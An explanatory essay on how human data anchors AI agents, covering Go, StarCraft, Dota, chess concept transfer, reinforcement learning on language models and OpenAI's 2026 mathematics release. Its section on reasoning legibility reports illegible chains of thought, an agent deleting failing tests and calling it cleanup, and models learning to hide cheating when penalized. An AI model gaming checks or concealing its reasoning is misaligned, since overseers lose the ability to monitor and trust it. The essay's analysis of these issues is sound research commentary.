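On March 10, 2016, in the second game of its match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Professionals thought that a stone there gave the opponent too much territory. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. AlphaGo won the game. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine until he saw this move.

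AlphaGo's proposals came from a network trained on human games, so the move had to overcome a prior learned from human play. The search rule was close to AlphaGo Zero's, in which each simulation follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the move's average value and U is a bonus for rarely tried moves. For a move nobody has simulated yet, U is c × P × √(total visits), where P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant.

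Suppose c is 1, an untried move starts with a Q of 0, and the leading move's score has settled at 0.05. An untried move then gets its first simulation when P × √(total visits) passes 0.05.

| Prior probability of the move | Simulations before the first try |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.5 billion |

The search takes a hundred times as long to try a move that is ten times rarer. The exact figures depend on c and the score to beat. Since AlphaGo did reach move 37, its threshold must have been lower than the one in the table.

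After the first try, the value estimate matters far more than the prior. If the first evaluation is 0.2, the move is ahead, and the search returns to it until its average falls below the others'. Most of the simulations end up on that move, and AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* says the move needed a very high value to overcome its low human probability. That value came partly from a network trained on games AlphaGo's networks had played against themselves, and partly from fast simulated games. So human games determined which moves AlphaGo considered early, but it had a separate way of judging them.

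Search can miss a good move if the prior is so low that the move is never tried, as in the bottom row, or if the move's first evaluation is too low. If move 37's first evaluation had been −0.05, the second try in the example would have come only after 4 million simulations, because the bonus halves after one visit and the gap it must close doubles. Moves whose benefits appear only after a long sequence are the most likely to look bad at first. More search helps with both problems, but slowly, and it didn't protect KataGo from the ring attack, where the value estimates were wrong.

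The human prior may also have caused AlphaGo's only loss in the match. AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game until Lee played move 78, which many professionals called divine. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, later explained that its networks hadn't rated the move as likely, and AlphaGo misplayed the continuation.

### AlphaStar and human strategies

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at every step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe three ways the agent AlphaStar used human games.

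1. Imitation supplied the starting weights. The network learned to predict actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then trained further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players.
2. A KL penalty held the agent near this imitator throughout reinforcement learning.
3. Human build orders gave it goals. For each race's main agent, training sampled a human game and extracted a summary, consisting of the first 20 buildings and units the player made and a list of what else appeared later. In some games the agent earned extra reward for following the summary.

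The researchers explain all this by the difficulty of exploration, not by conventions. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will at first use aircraft badly and lose, so training pushes it back to ground units. Random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well. From human games, the agent can learn that such strategies exist and roughly how to carry them out.

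AlphaStar also trained in a league of opponents. Main agents played against themselves and against saved copies of everyone in the league. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents or in the league as a whole. Most exploiters were periodically reset to the imitator's weights, so human play was a repeated source of new attacks as well as the starting point for training.

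Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data contributed in shorter training runs on one map, with Protoss playing Protoss and no exploiters.

| Human data used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Human starting weights, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Starting weights and lasting penalty | 1,400 |
| Starting weights, penalty and build orders | 1,540 |

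A program that never acts has a rating of 0 on this scale, and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent has 418. The agent without human data was therefore weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. (Ratings are stretched compared with the Go ratings given earlier. A 200-point lead here means winning about two games in three.)

In StarCraft, reinforcement learning from a human start added only 84 points to imitation, while the lasting penalty added another 380. The human start alone also did little in Diplomacy, but for a different reason. A Diplomacy agent must share its allies' conventions, and two-player StarCraft has no allies. In StarCraft, the penalty kept the agent from forgetting strategies it would need later.

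In StarCraft, the anchor improved measured performance, at least in runs of this length. The runs stopped after 10 billion steps, which would take a little over two days at the full training run's pace of about 50,000 steps a second for each agent. The final system trained for 44 days. An anchor is most useful early, before the agent has had time to learn for itself, so the comparison probably overstates its benefit. The test opponents were also derived from human data. Some followed strategies that the researchers had picked by hand, and the rest came from the league. An agent with strange but sound strategies would still have had to beat them, so this matters less than the length of the runs.

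The ratings don't separate novel moves from well-executed familiar ones, but the paper contains one clear case of the anchor suppressing something. AlphaStar's interface let it select units anywhere on the map and target places outside its camera view more precisely than a person could. It doesn't seem to have exploited either ability, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the human prior. They counted this as a benefit because they wanted a fair contest, but it would have been a drawback for a designer who only wanted to win.

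The final agents played anonymously on the official game server, 30 games for each race, and reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three ranked above 99.8% of ranked players. The imitator had averaged 3,699, above 84% of players, so the penalty allowed a very large improvement over the anchor. The agents were still not superhuman. Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO who worked on the project, had a rating of about 6,335, higher than any of the three. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was precise but didn't feel superhuman.

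In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. That version had looser limits on how often it could act and wasn't restricted to a camera view. A prototype with the camera restriction then lost to Komincz. The researchers note that anonymous games against changing opponents don't directly test whether one person could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, which is how KataGo's attackers succeeded.

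### OpenAI Five without human games

Dota 2 is another real-time game with hidden information, played by two teams of five. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five by self-play for ten months. An early version lost two exhibition matches to professional teams in August 2018, but a later one beat Team OG, the world champions, on April 13, 2019. That version also beat 99.4% of online players, so a few people found ways to win.

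The result shows that imitation isn't necessary for a long, complicated video game. Designers still supplied human knowledge in other ways, as they did in GIGAFLOW's driving simulator. Vinyals and colleagues point out that OpenAI Five used hand-designed rewards, relied on hard-coded programs for some parts of play, and played with a limited set of characters under simplified rules. It also wasn't limited to a camera view of the game.

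The scale of training may explain much of the contrast with AlphaStar's agent trained without human data, which was weak. OpenAI Five learned from about 2 million frames every two seconds. At that rate for ten months, it would have processed some 26 trillion frames, more than 2,000 times the 10 billion steps in AlphaStar's comparison. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a frame and a step aren't the same unit and the games differ. But the explanation fits the driving results, where the anchor helped less as training grew longer.

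AlphaStar and OpenAI Five don't provide good evidence of how many of their ideas people found worth adopting. The evidence is better for Go and chess, because players keep complete records.

### What Go players took up

After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go." *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes the remark as evidence of the limits of human creativity. Master was first trained on human games, but evidently that didn't keep it from showing him something new.

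Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They scored each move by how close its estimated chance of winning came to that of KataGo's choice in the same position, using 10,000 simulated continuations per move. Move quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

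Their definition of a novel move is broader than the one above. It is the first move in a game that produces a sequence absent from all earlier games in the data, whether the move is good or bad. The earlier it comes, the more novel the game. After AlphaGo, novel moves began to come earlier, although they should come later each year as the stock of known sequences grows.

The researchers then estimated how the quality of novel and non-novel moves changed, controlling for differences between players and between stages of the game. The table shows quality relative to non-novel moves played before AlphaGo, which are set to zero.

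| Kind of move | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not novel | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, human Go players usually played worse when they departed from known sequences. Afterwards, their novel moves were nearly as good as their familiar ones, and better than the familiar moves of earlier decades.

Memorizing the programs' moves may explain part of this improvement, but not all of it. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and Shin and colleagues found that the quality of those moves rose too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 the sequence is already new in 99% of games, so players could not have memorized a reply. Players also got better at answering opponents who had just departed from KataGo's line.

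A comparison over time can't by itself establish that the programs were the cause. *Computers and chess masters* describes a helpful natural experiment in which Korean Go players serving in the army, without access to an open program, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. But AlphaGo and several self-taught programs appeared within about two years, so none of this evidence distinguishes between what people learned from programs that began with human games and what they learned from self-taught ones.

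The change in openings was smaller than Shin and colleagues' result might suggest. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analyzed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Moves 3 to 5 followed a similar pattern. A map that grouped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves showed no new groups. Japanese professionals had diversified openings far more in the early 1930s, without computers, though almost all of those experiments had died out by the 1990s.

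The two findings are compatible if players learned new variations within familiar types of opening. Beheim favors the interpretation that people and programs converged. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a self-taught program's much more often since such programs became public in 2017. If people and programs did converge, a human model trained on today's games would be a less restrictive anchor for a Go program than one trained on games from 2015.

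### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without human games but still arrived at many human ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found these ideas by examining its network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for the ideas that people didn't share and tried to teach them to people.

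1. They searched for directions in the network's internal activity that distinguish the line of play AlphaZero prefers from lines it rejects. Each direction is a candidate concept.
2. They gathered positions that illustrate each concept and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them. They kept a concept only if this version then did better on the remaining positions. The filtering at this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
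3. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed another 27.1%.

The researchers roughly measured how much more varied AlphaZero's ideas were by counting the independent directions that each set of games produced in the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and grandmasters' games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. By this measure, most of what AlphaZero represents also appears in human play, but the count doesn't show how much each direction matters for winning.

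Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They first worked through one set without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles with no explanation in words, and finally attempted a new set on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
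|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group that saw ordinary puzzles, so practice or luck with the second set could account for some of the gain. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves.

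In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which a few moves later let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a loss of 3 points by the usual count, and come out with the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn's advance.

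Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero finds such plans because it doesn't share people's assumptions about which ideas suit which positions. A penalty on each departure from human play would fall on several steps of a plan like this one, while the benefit appears only at the end. With a weak penalty, the agent could still choose the plan because it also counts the eventual win. Nobody has tested whether a chess program anchored to people would find these concepts. Jacob and colleagues tested an anchored chess agent, but they measured its strength and its resemblance to human play.

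### Different anchors, different costs

Move 37 can be used to compare the kinds of human influence. Suppose the move raised AlphaGo's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points over the best ordinary move. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the move raised its expected score by 0.05.

If the agent only starts from human play or uses a human prior to guide its search, its final choice carries no penalty, and it can play the move once the search finds it. Under a lasting KL(policy, anchor) penalty, always playing the move gives a divergence of 9.2 nats, the natural logarithm of 10,000, so the agent will do it only if λ is below 0.05 / 9.2, or about 0.005. Diplodocus, which topped the Diplomacy tournament, acted with a λ of 0.0001, though its rewards were on a different scale.

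Strict limits restrict novel moves more. A rule that drops every move with a human probability below 1 in 1,000 excludes move 37, however good it is. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could play it at most one time in a hundred.

The experiments support the first part of this ordering only loosely. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 result against Master suggests that starting from human play does some lasting harm, but Master also had handcrafted features. Lasting penalties for departing from human play made agents stronger in StarCraft. In Hanabi they also helped up to a limit, beyond which agents scored about a point below the best methods. The agents in these two games were either near human level or playing a game with little left to discover. Go programs are far stronger than people, so a fixed human anchor could hold them back much more.

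Only a few experiments, including those with AlphaStar and the eight Hanabi agents, changed the anchor and kept nearly everything else the same. None of them followed an agent well past human level. AlphaStar kept the penalty throughout training, and its comparisons don't include a run that removes the penalty once the agent is stronger than the policy trained to imitate humans. Such a run could show whether the penalty was still helping the agents on day 44 or had begun to hold them back.

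## What the tradeoff means for language models meant to exceed people

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people. Reinforcement learning then starts from this base model, so human data influences the model through its starting weights even if the KL penalty is zero. This starting point also limits exploration, because training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and at first it produces roughly what the base model would.

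In Diplomacy and Hanabi, agents that started from human-trained weights soon moved away from human play. Moving away from human behavior may be harder for language models. A self-play agent always has an opponent it can sometimes beat, but a language model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no reward to learn from.

### Counting what a model can reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied models trained on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a final answer is right or whether code passes its tests. They used a measure called pass@k. The researchers draw k answers to a problem and count it as solved if at least one is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a large k shows whether the model can reach a correct answer at all. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

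pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two models can therefore swap places as k grows. Here is an invented test with two problems:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Training has quadrupled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but it has also made problem B much harder to reach.

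Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but their base models caught up and passed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. On a harder one, the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model could. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also read solutions to the hardest problems, and for most of them found at least one sound solution from each model.

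In theory, the anchored objective should not cause this loss of reach. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the ideal anchored policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the chance of solving a problem can only rise. The narrowing must therefore come from the training process. One likely cause is that all problems share the same model weights, so learning a favorite approach for many problems can crowd out a rare approach that a few problems need. Yue and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, and pass@1 stayed about the same while pass@128 fell considerably. They tested only one setting, but the result gives no sign that a penalty protects rare solutions.

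Fine-tuning a base model on the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did raise its score at every k. The researchers concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ones. They left open whether much more training would change this.

### Longer training and a little teaching

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that such tests stopped training too soon and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a weak KL penalty but periodically replaced the anchor with the current policy. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had.

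That is a limited counterexample to a fixed ceiling. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the puzzles were closer to games than to research, since a program can generate and check as many as needed for training.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why ordinary training stalls at the hardest problems. GRPO learns only from differences between the answers in a group, so a problem contributes nothing when all the answers are wrong. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves 2% of the time yields at least one success in about 15% of groups. If the model solves it 0.1% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups contain a success.

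Their method adds a small amount of help where the signal disappears.

1. Draw 256 answers to each problem to find out which problems the model solves easily, rarely or never.
2. Pick 10 problems that it rarely solves and 10 just beyond its reach. Fine-tune the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to these 20.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but still gives enough successes to learn from.
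4. Repeat, for three rounds in all.

This method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new ideas came from the teacher, and a model at the frontier has no stronger teacher except people. The method therefore helps weaker models catch up more than it helps the best models get ahead.

A model may also surpass its base model using only steps the base model could already take. Suppose that a proof needs 30 steps and the base model would get each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole proof is one in 10³⁰, which is too small for repeated sampling to help. If practice on short problems raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the chance of completing the proof rises to about 0.12%, and the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 27%. This effect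 can appear on research problems but not on benchmarks made of short problems.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built a test from unsolved math problems. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogs them. Of the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 that he considered difficult and important. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access.

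The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A human only has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Four other recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets.

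| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems produced nothing, and the whole effort cost over $220,000. This was effectively a pass@k test with a very small k, so it is weak evidence about Astra's limits. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail three times in a row 73% of the time.

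Some failures may also occur because a model finds the right idea but runs out of money before it finishes writing the proof in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved another Erdős conjecture in 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep known result from scratch.

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's release earlier that month settled many of them at once.

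### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They cover 372 families of results, and an unnamed internal model produced most of the work. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%.

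Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from the company.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The model attempted about 4,000 problems | Reported by OpenAI |
| An average result took computing worth three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Reported by OpenAI |
| Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent | Reported by OpenAI, with prompts for only ten results |
| 42% of the main results have complete Lean proofs | Anyone can run the proofs; people must still compare the statements with the original problems |
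| OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 within days | Recorded in the public repository |

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians on how to publish the results. Some reports said the panel had confirmed them, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the panel had not endorsed them.

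There is reason to be careful with OpenAI's own accounts. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The 2026 results have held up far better. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable and worries mainly about those without Lean proofs, which are more than half.

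A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is correct. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written proof don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI also says a model has proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics underlying particle physics, but it is holding back the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it.

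### New methods or familiar ones

The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros lie on one vertical line, with real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver near the edge of the region where they can occur, and the sliver became narrower farther up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The result has a Lean proof, which others have replicated, and its statement is only nine lines long, so an error in translating it into Lean is unlikely. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who proved this would win a Fields Medal, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

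The method seems less new than the result. Leech and colleagues write that the paper proves a new sieve (a technique for estimating how many numbers survive a series of exclusions) and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. That fits the idea of a model that gets further than people had by combining known steps.

Another result looks more like a new approach. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition. But it depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

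Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a model might find by searching through candidates. The rest need a general argument. Infobae also reports that several mathematicians say some of the answers contradicted what experts believed. But critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* say that the solutions haven't opened new fields of understanding and that some repeat work people had already done.

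So a model that starts from human text can still reach results that people haven't. AlphaGo's move 37 was an early example. It is harder to say whether reinforcement learning took OpenAI's model beyond what its base model could already do. Yue and colleagues' test would require drawing thousands of answers from the base model on the same problems, and nobody outside OpenAI can do that.

It is also unknown how a system that never saw human mathematics would do. AlphaProof started from human proofs too.

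### Whether the reasoning stays in human language

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers usually reward only the answer. Only the model itself has to understand the reasoning, so nothing in the reward stops the reasoning from drifting into a private language, much as Hanabi agents in self-play drifted into arbitrary codes. The reasoning is readable at first because the base model writes as people do.

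DeepSeek, a Chinese company, saw some of this drift in 2025. It trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples from people. The model reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples. It then rewarded the model for the share of its reasoning written in the language of the question. DeepSeek reported that this reward lowered performance slightly.

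Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured a larger loss in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. When they forced a model that mixed Chinese and English to keep to one language, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell by 5.6 percentage points. They applied the restriction only while the model was answering, so a model trained from the start to reason in one language might lose less, as R1 did.

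In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models. Most of them produced passages that neither people nor other models could follow, more often on harder questions, and then returned to clear prose for the final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. When Jose made a model answer from only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable passages seem to help the model answer. But when he sampled many answers to the same question, the readable attempts were no less accurate than the others. Part of the illegibility may therefore be a side effect that training leaves in place, and removing it might do little harm to performance.

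OpenAI has said that reasoning became harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra.

Anchoring a model's language to human text limits the model less than anchoring its ideas, at least in principle. A penalty on unusual words doesn't rule out an unusual proof, since the proof can be written in ordinary English. But readable reasoning isn't always honest. A coding agent that deletes a failing test can describe the deletion as a cleanup. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing openly about cheating, it learned to cheat without saying so. Keeping the reasoning close to human text, without penalizing particular thoughts, at least doesn't teach the model to hide them.

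The October manuscripts have the same problem, since their proofs might be right but people will struggle to use them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it out. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calling some of the texts AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

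### When nobody can judge the answer

In the earlier worked example, at λ = 0.2, the agent chose the discovery and the exploit about 49% of the time each. If a checker rejects the exploit, setting its reward to 0, the discovery's probability rises to about 96% and the average true value rises from 1.49 to 2.91. Loosening the anchor then only helps. A checker that missed the exploit one time in ten, at random, would do nearly as well, but one that accepted it every time would not help.

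Lean comes close to the good kind of checker because a program verifies every step, so a proof can be completely alien to people and still be right. Epoch AI runs its checker in an isolated environment and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the given statement from permitted axioms. The checker could still have a bug, or the statement might not match what people meant.

Checking is also getting faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days in September 2026. By November, the company said the same job took 30 hours. A few months earlier, Meta had claimed to translate 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors, so it still matters who checks the translation.

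Mathematicians want more than correctness, however. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, argued in October that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that pursuing it blindly now harms the field, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Lean can't measure whether a proof explains anything, so a model trained only to satisfy Lean is still trained on a proxy, though a much better one than most.

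Advice and policy can't be checked the way Lean checks proofs. A model might recommend a change to a country's pension system that no economist would have proposed. The effects would take decades to appear, happen only once, and be mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in that time. A panel of economists could rate the plan in advance, but they might not recognize a real advance or a clever mistake.

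Silver and Sutton would measure consequences instead of asking raters. For pensions, that means running small trials and tracking early indicators, which are proxies too, like raters' judgments. Learning this way is also slow, and a bad trial hurts the people in it.

People who want the anchor to restrain the model would treat the panel's score as weak evidence and keep λ large. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then sample from the best-rated tenth of the plans that human advisers might propose. It would do better than a typical adviser if the ratings are at all accurate, but it would almost never propose a plan that nobody had thought of. That limitation is easy to accept for a pension system and harder to accept for a pandemic that existing plans can't stop.

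Farquhar and colleagues' overseer could approve a new plan if the model could make the plan's merits clear before anyone tried it. Cohen and colleagues' cautious anchor would instead ask a person for help where models of human behavior disagree, but this helps little if the person doesn't know either.

Staying compatible with people matters more for a pension plan than for a proof. A Lean proof remains correct even if nobody understands it, but officials have to carry out a pension plan, explain it, and adjust it when conditions change. A plan they can't follow would probably fail even if it scored well in a simulation.

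Developers can sometimes split advice into parts that a program or a later measurement can check. A pension plan, for example, rests on forecasts of births, wages and returns, which can later be checked against the actual figures. The recommendation itself is harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened under another plan. If developers rewarded only the forecasts, the model could learn to exploit this by favoring the plans with the most predictable effects.
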